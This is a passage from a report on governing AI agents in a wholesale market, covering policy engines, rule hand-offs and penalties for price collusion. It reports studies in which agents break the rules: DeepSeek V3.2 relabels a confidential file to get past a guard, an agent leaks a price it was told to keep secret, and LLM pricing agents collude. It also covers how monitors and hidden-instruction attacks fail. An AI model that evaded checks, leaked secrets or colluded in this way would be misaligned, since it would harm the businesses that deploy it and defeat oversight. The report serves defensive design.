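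Prompts worked much less well for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who put a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt and found no reliable improvement over 90 runs, whereas monitoring with penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Prompts likely worked better on X's agents because those agents could recognise the forbidden act and gave up only one point by asking for approval. In the simulated market, acting independently reduced the firms' profit in every round, and no single act was clearly the breach. Both experiments used small or older models, so current rates may differ, but prompts are probably better suited to banning clear acts when agents lose little by choosing a permitted alternative.

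For the wholesale market, a sensible design would use a language model to sort each free-text message into categories, such as offer, complaint or price discussion, and code to apply the rule to the result. The model can still misclassify a message, but it can't add exceptions to the rule.

### When rules conflict

Suppose selling agents must quote a price within ten minutes of any request and must not quote on produce under a food-safety recall. When a retailer asks for a price on recalled spinach, the agent has to break one of the rules.

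The grammar helps the operator find such conflicts in advance, because software can search for pairs of rules with the same aim, opposite deontics, and overlapping attributes and conditions. This works only if the rules share definitions. Otherwise the software may not recognise that "quote a price" and "send an offer" are the same act. The operator must first encode the rules in the grammar, and *IG Parser* (2025) is a software package for doing so.

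Lawyers have long settled conflicts between rules with three principles. A rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. These principles can conflict with each other, as when an old rule is specific and a new one is general, so it is safer to write an explicit priority into each rule.

Access-control software often uses a simpler principle, that any prohibition overrides any permission. This settles the spinach case if the operator lets prohibitions override duties too, but it doesn't help when two duties conflict. If a supplier's agent promises its last pallet of tomatoes to two retailers, refusing both breaks both promises. The operator needs a rule for which retailer gets the pallet and what the supplier owes the other.

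Priority by authority also requires software to track where a permission came from. X tested this in 96 matched runs for each of two guards, which are programs that check an agent's action before it takes effect. The agent could convert or relabel the confidential file, which changed its visible permission to "allowed" although the owner's original ban still stood. The guard that read the visible permission let 22 of the 96 files out, while the guard that checked the original ban and whether anyone had lifted it let none out.

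DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22, and two of the four models never did it. In one run, DeepSeek recognised that the rule blocked the better-paying route, relabelled the file and sent it, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. A restriction should therefore last until someone with the authority to lift it does so. If the grocery chain's maximum price is confidential and its buying agent copies the figure into a summary, the summary should be confidential too.

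### Who makes and changes the rules

A market needs a procedure for changing its rules, whether its members or its operator write them. The Model Context Protocol project has published one that a market could adapt. Only the project's Lead Maintainers, who have final authority, can propose a change to how it is governed. They must give the reason and the exact wording, and allow at least five days for comment. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve the change in a recorded vote, and the legal entity that houses the project must also agree. Seats belong to individuals, not to their employers. In August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) described a different arrangement at A2A, a steering committee with representatives of eight companies.

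Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced further rules for technical changes to MCP alongside the July specification. At least twelve months must pass between marking a feature as deprecated and removing it, and a change on the standards track can't become final until the project's test suite covers it. A market operator could likewise publish example messages that comply with each new rule and others that break it, and give retailers time to adjust their agents. But it can't wait a year to close a loophole that agents are exploiting every minute, so it could have the power to make emergency rule changes that lapse after, say, seven days unless the members confirm them.

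Everyone also has to know which version of a rule applied to a given deal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put all the rules in a public file that nobody can alter during a run, with a permanent identifier for each rule and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Each enforcement record refers to the rule's identifier and the file's fingerprint. When the market's members amend a rule, the operator would publish a new file with a new fingerprint, and retailers would have to update any prompt that still contains the old wording.

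### What the agent protocols provide

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), Kang and Diponegoro examined whether agent protocols themselves support this kind of governance. They compared five protocols, as of June 2026, against six needs: membership, deliberation, voting, recorded dissent, escalation to humans and audit. A protocol gets two points for each need it meets fully and one for each it meets partly, for a maximum of 12.

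| Protocol | Purpose | Score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | 1 | Session records (audit) |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | 1 | Published agent descriptions (membership) |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Exchanging messages | 2 | Conversation roles (membership), negotiation messages (deliberation) |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Routing messages | 0 | None |
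| ERC-8004 | Establishing trust | 2 | Identity registry (membership), blockchain history (audit) |

Some of these scores need correcting. ACP's developers had already merged it into A2A by the time of the comparison, and i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)* repository has been read-only since 27 August 2025. The core concepts listed there include messages, runs and pauses for outside input, but not the "propose" and "counter" messages that Kang and Diponegoro credit it with. ACP's point for deliberation, the only one any protocol earned, is therefore doubtful.

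MCP has changed since June. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a final version in July that removes protocol-level sessions, which were part of the reason MCP received a point for audit. The new version also starts to phase out MCP's own logging feature in favour of outside tools, but it standardises the labels that let an investigator follow one request across several systems. It still has no tamper-evident log, so one point for audit remains generous.

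Kang and Diponegoro give every protocol zero for escalation to humans, which seems too strict. An MCP server can pause and ask a user to confirm an action, such as deleting three files. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how an A2A task can stop in a state that means "input required" or "authorisation required". Neither protocol sets out when an agent must consult a person, but both provide a way to ask, which meets part of the need. One extra point each would bring MCP and A2A to 2.

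They also report that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A. T-Systems, an IT services company, documents a required "governed-execution" extension in an undated guide to its agent platform. The extension carries identity information for governance checks, not votes or debates, so it would hardly affect the score. Even with these corrections, no protocol scores more than 2 out of 12. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). This may make common extensions easier.

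### Whether agents need to vote

The low scores matter only if the six needs are the right ones. Kang and Diponegoro derive them partly from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of democratic debate and from *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings. They acknowledge that other traditions might produce a different list. Deliberation, voting and recorded dissent, which are all needs of an assembly, make up half of the 12 points.

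In a wholesale market, a buying agent and a selling agent have to agree on their own deal, but they don't need a collective position on anything. The suppliers and retailers may well want to vote on the market's rules, but people can hold that vote themselves, without support from the protocol. They would have to decide how to weight the votes. One vote per company protects small grocers but encourages large firms to register subsidiaries, while votes in proportion to turnover would give control to the largest chains. Letting the agents vote would be worse, because one owner can run many of them, as on Moltbook.

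Voting makes more sense for a panel that answers one question. In Kang and Diponegoro's example, five agents decide whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements. The agents vote in secret, a security reviewer's objection stays on the record, and low average confidence sends the decision to a human. This could combine judgements well, but the organisation that owns the decision can build it with ordinary software. Kang and Diponegoro accept that governance systems can work without support in the protocol, but argue that common message types would save each developer from rebuilding the same functions.

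A bigger problem with the list is that Kang and Diponegoro treat enforcement as part of deliberation and voting. A protocol could therefore score 12 out of 12 and still provide no way to refuse a bid above a credit limit. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in MCP and A2A that matter more to a market, including contracts for delegating tasks to agents and evidence of compliance. It is not obvious that a message protocol should fill these gaps. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft standard for authorising agents, treats governance as a separate layer.

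### Separating the agents that make, carry out and judge rules

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Ruan proposes three independent branches, modelled on the separation of powers in a state. One sets the task's limits and rules, another does the work within them, and the third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design for cross-border payments, which would run on a blockchain whose foundation employs Ruan. The paper reports no trial of the design, so the case for separation rests on argument, which is plausible. In the wholesale market, separation would stop a selling agent from redefining "binding offer" after breaking one.

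Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a more modest separation into their simulated market. One program looks for evidence of collusion, another chooses a response from the published rules, and a controller carries out only responses that the rules allow, so no component can make up a penalty.

The main objection to using AI agents for all three branches is that agents built on one model are not independent. A message that convinces a buying agent that an inflated price is "standard" may also convince a judge that runs on the same model. Suppose a judge misses 10% of breaches. Adding a second judge with the same error rate would reduce this to 1% if their errors were independent, but adding a copy that misses mostly the same breaches would leave it close to 10%. Different models also make correlated errors, so using them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bracale Syrnikov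 and colleagues also cite a warning that overseeing agents can collude with each other.

Separating roles still has some value when every agent runs on the same model. A judge that has no permission to trade can't profit from its own ruling, and a trading agent that can't edit the rules has to break them where others can see. But these limits don't make the judge's reasoning more reliable, so the market would still need code for the clear cases and people for appeals. The judge also needs to be independent of the operator. An operator that takes a commission on every sale earns more when prices are high, so the retailers should have a say in who appoints the judge.

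## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

Blocking prevents harm, so it suits irreversible actions, such as disclosing a secret or paying a fraudster. It requires a check between an agent's decision to act and the action, and how well it works depends on where that check is placed.

### Where to put the check

Suppose the grocery chain's buying agent may pay up to $1.40 for a lettuce, and no supplier should learn this limit. The chain could put an instruction in the agent's prompt, restrict its permissions, add a check to its code, filter its messages or have an employee approve them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes all five measures as useful but incomplete, and argues for adding a policy engine outside the agent.

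| Where the check sits | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing for certain, though breaches become less frequent | Any breach the agent commits anyway |
| Access permissions | Any use of a tool or file outside the agent's permissions | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Checks inside the agent | Mistakes that the developer foresaw | A bypass by an agent that can write and run code |
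| Content filters | Single messages with recognisable forbidden content | Breaches that depend on earlier steps |
| Human approval | Any action that a well-informed reviewer rejects | Breaches before the request, and a tired reviewer's mistakes |
| Outside policy engine | Any action that breaks a rule the engine can evaluate, including rules about earlier steps | Actions that bypass the engine, and harms that no rule describes |

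Prompts are the easiest safeguard to add, but they can fail even with recent models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a commercial lease negotiation in which the seller's agent, running on GPT-5.6-Terra, was explicitly told not to disclose its reservation price of $350,000. After the two sides agreed on terms, the agent sent the buyer's agent a confirmation with its internal analysis attached, including the $350,000 figure. The finished documents passed all the automatic checks.

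An agent can also break a rule it was never told about. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a research agent that logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, then mentions the fix in a customer email. Both agents act sensibly given what they know, but only the research department's records show that the name is secret. Wu and Gong tested eight models in such workflows, telling each agent only its own department's policies. The share of risky cases in which the models broke company policy ranged from 14% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 98% (GPT-5.4-mini).

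Permissions block actions, but they usually ignore what the agent has already done. The buying agent has to know its price limit and send messages to suppliers in order to negotiate, and the permissions it needs for this also let it leak the limit. Checks inside the agent can take its past actions into account, but they run under the agent's own authority, and nobody outside the agent can update or enforce them independently.

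A content filter that removed "$1.40" from every message the agent sends would keep the price secret, but the chain's finance agent may need that number for its report. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) defines a leak as information reaching the wrong recipient. When its filter detects a sensitive value, it checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it and changes the message only if the recipient isn't.

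Human approval draws on judgement that no written rule can replace, but it does not scale. If 500 buying agents each ask for approval ten times a day and each request takes a minute, the reviewers need about 83 hours a day and would probably start approving requests without reading them. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a policy engine should request selectively, after checking the agent's execution path and gathering the context the reviewer needs.

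### How rules fade as agents hand work on

A rule in a prompt can weaken when one agent passes work to another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. In one of its examples, an instruction not to delete files outside a certain folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in an agent's memory.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a requirement is reworded as it passes between agents. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent correctly noticed that an action, such as sending a document outside the company, lacked a required approval. A model then wrote a hand-off note, and another agent chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. When the note kept the original finding intact, the last agent never took the forbidden action. When the note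 left the missing approval for the next agent to deal with, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of runs and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2% of runs but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9%.

The damaged notes often still mentioned the approval, so a search for missing words would not catch the problem. One note described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

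Sun and colleagues deliberately induced each kind of hand-off, so these percentages don't measure how often rules weaken in ordinary use. They also had the last agent treat the note as authoritative and not stop for mere caveats, which made a weakened note more dangerous. The tasks were synthetic, with a fixed list of possible actions. Still, the comparison with intact notes is fair, and it shows that a correct finding early in a chain gives little protection if later agents only learn of it second-hand.

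Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged notes that had led to the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs by restoring four facts: that work must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do in the meantime. This reduced forbidden actions to zero. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation before acting reduced them to 1.6%, but left the note as damaged as before, so the next agent to read it would face the same risk. In a separate comparison, adding only a clear stop label eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. A market operator could apply this by requiring agents to hand over work using a form with a mandatory field for anything that must not happen yet.

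Li and colleagues propose keeping the rules outside the conversation. Each rule is a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date. Software checks every consequential action against the current records before the agent takes it, so enforcement does not depend on what the agent remembers.

Part of this design was tested on 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. Without any defence, private information went somewhere it should not have in 68.9% of the runs. Filtering the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but the share of runs with a leak anywhere fell only to 68.8%, because the information had already passed between agents or into their shared memory. Checking every internal transfer as well reduced that share to 5.7%.

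This was a replay of old records, so the agents could not react when the software removed something from a message. It shows which leaks a check could have caught, but not whether the agents would still have finished their work. The results also depended heavily on the details of the policy. On runs set aside for testing, the strictest policy stopped every leak but kept none of the permitted content in the final answers. A policy that distinguished between types of information kept all the permitted content and allowed leaks in 1.7% of runs.

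### Scoring an action against its history

Kaptein and colleagues give a formal account of what an outside policy engine does. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is its execution path so far, s\* is the action it proposes and Σ is the shared state. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Under the rule against quoting a price to a retailer after opening its credit file, for example, the policy returns 1 if s\* is a quote and P includes the opened file.

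Access permissions are a special case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action. Prompts don't fit the formula because they change what an agent is likely to propose but don't evaluate it. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result) so that an auditor can later reproduce each decision. If a language model helps to judge an action, its answer is recorded as a step in the path, and the policy applies a fixed rule to it.

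The engine combines the results of all the policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the combined score is v = 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

An engine that blocked everything would prevent every violation and make the agents useless. The organisation therefore sets a risk budget B and tries to

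maximise E[∑u] subject to E[∑v_T] ≤ B,

where u is the usefulness of each task, v_T is its score at the final step and E means the expected value. If 1,000 tasks are running and each has a final score of 0.0001, they use up a budget of 0.1. A single task with a score of 0.1 would use the same amount. This gives a manager a way to compare many small risks with one large one, although the basic version counts a leaked price list and a shipment of contaminated spinach as one violation each. Kaptein and colleagues say that adding costs for different violations would be easy.

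The product formula is harder to defend because it assumes that violations of different policies are independent, and policies often react to the same facts. In the example, the true combined probability is 0.5 if every action that breaks the first policy also breaks the second, and 0.7 if no action breaks both. The error grows with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, but if all twenty respond to the same suspicious word, the true probability may be only 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would block.

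The budget can also miss risk because it counts only the score at a task's final step. One of the paper's example policies scores only actions that send data outside the organisation, based on the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched. Suppose an agent sends an external email that scores 0.4, which the engine allows, and then finishes the task by saving a file, which scores zero. The task would use none of the budget unless another policy carried the earlier risk forward.

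Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, and they work for Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against actual violations, so a budget of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any known rate of breaches. This may matter less for now, because they expect most policies in practice to be yes-or-no rules, which return only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, and the independence assumption makes no difference. The function is already useful as a list of what a check needs to consider, but the probabilities and the budget remain unproven.

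### An information barrier in a bank

Banks keep the staff who advise on confidential deals apart from the staff who trade shares. Kaptein and colleagues use this information barrier to show why an engine needs a shared state. Their example has one agent on each side, and with some invented details it runs as follows:

1. The advisory agent opens a file on a client's secret plan to take over a manufacturer. It has permission to do so.
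2. It asks another agent for a summary of recent dealings in the manufacturer's shares. It has permission to delegate research, and its request doesn't mention the takeover.
3. The other agent, which works for the trading desk, looks up the dealings and replies. It has permission to do this too.

The advisory agent now has both trading information and the restricted file, and the trading side may have learned from its request that something is happening at the manufacturer. A permission check would allow all three steps. The trading agent's path contains only a routine request and a lookup. The advisory agent's path contains the restricted file and a request to a colleague, but doesn't show which side of the barrier the colleague is on.

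When the advisory agent opens the file, the engine records in the shared state that this agent now has information from the deal side. The shared state already shows that the other agent works with trading data. At step 2, before the request goes out, the barrier policy returns 1 because an agent with deal information is about to contact the trading side, and the engine blocks the request.

This works only if the records are up to date. In Kyvvu's product, changes to the shared state take a moment to reach every part of the system, so the engine can miss a breach when many agents act at nearly the same time. Making every check wait for the latest records would prevent this but slow all the agents down.

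The rule is also crude, because it would block a request about the canteen menu as readily as one about the manufacturer. A finer rule would block only messages that contain information from the deal file. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a similar case and concludes that a plain log of actions cannot establish whether a message contained such information, because the log shows who did what but not which information went where. The engine would need a record of each message's sources. Even that record can fail if a summary breaks the link to the original file, or if a person reads the information on one screen and types it into another.

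### What blocking costs in practice

Several research groups have built systems that block agents' actions and measured the drawbacks. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. For example, a rule might apply before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a relative and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which enforces rules across several agents. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. A rule can then block an outgoing email whose history includes both a secret file and a document from an untrusted source, even if different agents read them.

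Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, puts a small program next to each agent to intercept its messages. When the research agent's log leaves its department, this program attaches a signed token that identifies the source. Before the marketing agent emails a customer, its own program checks with the research department's program whether the item may go outside the company. The reply is only yes or no, so the marketing agent never learns what Titan is.

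| System and test | Breaches without and with blocking | Legitimate tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% | Milliseconds added |
| FORGE, five agents researching drug safety | 40 unauthorised lookups, then 0 | 15 of 15 in both cases | 59.4 seconds per task, then 67.3 |
| FORGE, documents with hidden instructions | 14.1% of attacks succeeded, then 0.9% | 83.7%, then 62.5% | 5.9 seconds per run, then 7.7 |
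| FORGE, same test with a stricter policy | 14.1% of attacks succeeded, then 0.6% | 83.7%, then 33.2% | 5.9 seconds per run, then 10.2 |
| Distributed Sentinel, office workflows | Blocked 96% of 160 breaches | Allowed roughly 28 to 30 of 40 | 0.1 seconds added per action |

Blocking prevented nearly all the breaches in these tests, but the loss of useful work ranged from nothing to more than half. The loss seems to depend mostly on whether a blocked agent had another way to finish its task. In the drug-safety test, an agent had to get a supervising agent's approval before looking up official drug labels. Without enforcement, agents usually skipped this step. With FORGE, a blocked agent received an explanation, got the approval and tried again, so it lost some time but completed the task.

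Enforcement can improve results. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, comparing agents with and without enforcement when both had the company's rules in their prompts. With enforcement, the average share of successful trials rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although it fell slightly for one of the three models. For instance, when an agent wrongly tried to cancel a booking, FORGE blocked the action before it could spoil the rest of the task.

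The results were less favorable in the tests with hidden instructions. Under the stricter policy, an agent that had read anything untrusted could no longer take any consequential action, because FORGE treats everything in an agent's context as a possible influence on its next action. This stops the agent from following an attacker's instructions, but also from paying a genuine invoice it has read. The milder policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. It let agents finish almost twice as many legitimate tasks, with nearly the same protection.

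A buying agent constantly reads messages from suppliers, all of which are untrusted, so the stricter policy would make it nearly useless. Under the milder policy, the retailer could state in advance which products the agent may buy and at what price, and the engine could allow any order within those terms, regardless of what the supplier had written.

CaMeL, a 2025 system that Palumbo and colleagues cite, changes the agent's design instead. The agent plans first and then carries out the plan, which separates its instructions from the data it handles, so text in a document can't redirect it. This design probably suits routine paperwork better than negotiation, where each step depends on what the other side just offered.

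Wrongly blocked actions are the least well measured drawback. Wu and Gong do not report them directly, but their figures for precision and accuracy imply that Distributed Sentinel blocked about 10 to 12 of 40 legitimate cases. They designed these cases to look like breaches, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. The security staff and developers in their user study guessed that it would be under 2%, but nobody measured it. A language model that judged each action separately blocked no legitimate cases and caught 74% of the breaches. It missed all 20 breaches in which someone could infer a secret from harmless-looking details.

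AgentSpec's results show the same problem. Its rules flagged 333 programs that a coding agent tried to run, but Wang and colleagues found that 58 of them were harmless. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robot instead, they caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models may write better rules, but model-written rules still need testing before anyone relies on them.

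Most of the delay comes from interrupted work rather than the checks themselves. FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests. In the drug-safety test, most of the extra eight seconds came from agents asking for approval and trying again. Distributed Sentinel's checks take longer, at a tenth of a second, but that is a minor delay in a negotiation between language models. Most of that time goes to running a small language model that works out what each message refers to.

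Before enforcing a new rule, an operator can check how often it would block harmless actions. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running the rule in a mode that flags violations but blocks nothing. If a rule against sharing price limits would have blocked 300 messages in a week and 280 of them were harmless, the operator should rewrite the rule before enforcing it.

### Where blocking cannot reach

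A policy engine can only block actions that pass through it. FORGE intercepts calls to tools and common web libraries, but an agent that runs its own code could open a network connection in another way. In the tests with hidden instructions, FORGE did not check the agents' final written answers, which is where the remaining attacks took effect. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, the engine may register one permitted action while the script performs fifty. Kaptein and colleagues recommend confining generated code to a controlled environment, or denying high-risk agents the ability to run code at all.

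Blocking also fails against an agent that works around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan their steps to stay below the engine's thresholds. That assumption looks doubtful because DeepSeek V3.2 got past a guard in X's experiment. A rule that covers the whole path makes workarounds harder, but someone has to think of that rule first.

The engine can also fail, and the operator then has to choose between stopping all the agents and letting them act unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues regard stopping as the only acceptable default where the law requires the safeguard. But in a fruit and vegetable market, stopping for an hour at dawn could leave suppliers with lorries full of lettuce and no buyers, so the operator would need a backup engine or a way for people to trade by phone.

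The most important limit for a market is that an organisation can't put a check inside another organisation's agent. Kaptein and colleagues cover agents within one organisation and leave the wider case to future work. If the grocery chain hires an outside company's agent, the chain may receive only the agent's logs, which would let it detect a breach but not prevent one. Reid and colleagues find that controls move steadily out of the deploying organisation's reach across the three governance tiers, towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

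Under a shared framework, the market operator can require every order and message to pass through its own engine and refuse those that break the rules. Yes-or-no queries like Wu and Gong's might let companies check each other's restrictions without revealing the reasons for them. But each company would have to run the software and answer honestly. Repeated queries could also gradually reveal a secret. For example, a supplier's agent could soon learn the chain's limit if it were able to ask whether the limit is above $1.20, then $1.30, then $1.40.

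In an open environment, the chain can control only what its own agents send and accept. It can stop its buying agent from disclosing the price limit, and it can refuse an offer from an agent without a valid credential. But once a supplier's agent has the limit, the chain can't stop that agent from passing it on. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, lists as unsolved the closely related problem of withdrawing authority or information after it has spread from one agent to others.

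## Using penalties and rewards to keep agents to the rules

Some harm appears only in a pattern of actions, so a policy engine cannot prevent it by blocking any single one. Suppose two suppliers' selling agents each quote $1.60 for a lettuce every morning for several weeks, although both could make a profit at $1.40. A supplier may lawfully ask $1.60, and the quote looks the same whether the agent chose it independently or learned that its rival would match it. An operator that blocked every quote above $1.40 would be setting the price itself, and that price would be too low whenever frost made lettuce scarce. The operator can instead allow the quotes, watch for the pattern and make it unprofitable.

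### How pricing agents come to collude

Economists study this problem in simulated markets where sellers of similar products set prices round after round. In the version that most of the research below uses, each unit costs $1 to make. If each seller does the best it can against the other's price, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.93, the monopoly price. Researchers place the actual price on a scale between the two:

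collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, so an average price of $1.70 scores about 0.5.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) put Q-learning programs into this market, which start by trying prices at random and learn from experience which are profitable. The programs never exchanged messages, but their prices settled well above the competitive level. The usual explanation is retaliation. A program that cuts its price sells more at first, but its rival then cuts too and both earn less for a while, so each learns not to cut its price.

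Economists dispute this explanation, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recounts. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, the extra profit from collusion fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered as the programs adapted to each other. Some researchers think the high prices come from errors that programs share when they learn together, rather than from retaliation. In one test, programs that cared only about immediate profit reached the competitive price once they could also learn from what other prices would have earned. If errors are the cause, better training could lower some prices without penalties.

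Language models need no such training, so a supplier can use one from the first day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 agents the same kind of market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. As Garra (2026) summarises in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, prices rose above the competitive level although nothing in the prompts mentioned collusion. The agents kept notes from round to round and often wrote that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers rewound some runs, replaced the agents' notes with text about avoiding a price war and ran the market again, and prices went up.

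Garra found a similar effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, a newer model than GPT-4. When the prompt included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", all seven runs ended above the competitive price, with an average index of 0.57. Prices ended slightly below the competitive level when another version of the prompt included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A supplier could therefore push up prices with an innocent-looking sentence.

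Newer models may collude less. *Position* (2026), which calls for certifying pricing agents before firms use them, reports that pairs of GPT-5.4 agents captured about 20% (±16 percentage points) of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

The same paper gives a reason not to rely on agents' stated reasoning to detect collusion. The researchers altered the internals of a small DeepSeek model to make it more or less collusive. The model's share of the possible extra profit ranged from 1% to 78%, but another model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. An operator therefore has to look for collusion mainly in prices and quantities.

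### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which a purely self-interested agent would choose to comply. Let π_C be a supplier's expected profit per round from colluding, π_N its profit from competing, p the chance of detection and S the penalty. Colluding is then worth π_C − pS on average. Competing is at least as good when π_N ≥ π_C − pS, which rearranges to

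pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ = π_C − π_N.

If collusion brings a supplier an extra $200 and the chance of detection is 0.25, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.25 = $800.

The published condition, however, mixes two time periods. Δπ is the gain in one round, but p is the chance of detection within a monitoring window, which may last many rounds. Suppose the window lasts five rounds and the chance of catching the supplier by the end of it is 0.25. The supplier gains $1,000 over those five rounds, so the penalty has to be at least $1,000/0.25 = $4,000. The formula as written gives $800, a fifth of that. The $800 figure is correct if 0.25 is the chance of detection in each round, because collusion then lasts four rounds on average and brings in $800.

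The form of the penalty also matters. Garra draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Two suppliers who face a flat $4,000 fine pay the same whether they overcharge by five cents or fifty, so if they collude, they may as well charge the higher price. If the penalty is three times the overcharge, each extra cent increases the amount they risk paying.

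The same calculation applies to rewards. An operator could pay each supplier an $800 rebate per round and withhold it after a breach, which would deter collusion as effectively as an $800 fine. But honest suppliers pay no fine, whereas the operator would have to pay every one of them the rebate, up to $48,000 a round with sixty suppliers. Rewards are more practical when they are small and supplement a penalty. For example, the operator could reduce the fine for a supplier that has changed its behaviour.

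### A simulated market with fines

The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a written ban on collusion had little effect, also tested a full set of penalties. It used Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total supply rises. Two firms each made two products, with a limit of 100 units per round. Each firm's agent saw the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept its own notes, but the agents could not message each other. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

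The experiment used six pairings of models. In three, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, the firms used different models from this group. Each pairing played 15 runs with no rules, 15 with a written ban in the prompt and 15 with enforcement, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

Under enforcement, a detector written in ordinary code examined the public record for four signs of collusion:

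- Both firms change their output sharply in the same direction at once.
- The firms' outputs of a product stay close together for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the sales of a product.
- A firm concentrates its output on one product.

When the detector found enough evidence, a controller applied escalating penalties to the firm. The first was a warning, which cost nothing. The second was a fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated breaches, with a minimum of $200. The last was suspension, which forced the firm's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two rounds of improved conduct earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level.

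The researchers then scored how far the firms had divided the market, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

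Enforcement lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

Pairs of agents running different models colluded about as much as pairs running the same model, so having suppliers use different models doesn't necessarily make a market safer. But agents can differ in other ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and that in theory collusion lasts only if sellers value future profits enough. A supplier that needs cash this week may undercut its rival whatever model it runs.

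The penalties corrected behaviour more than they deterred it. Over the 90 runs, the controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the runs had at least one of these. If the agents had weighed the penalties in advance, as the deterrence condition assumes, the controller should have issued few fines. Even the best runs showed some mild signs of collusion.

### Whether the fines did the work

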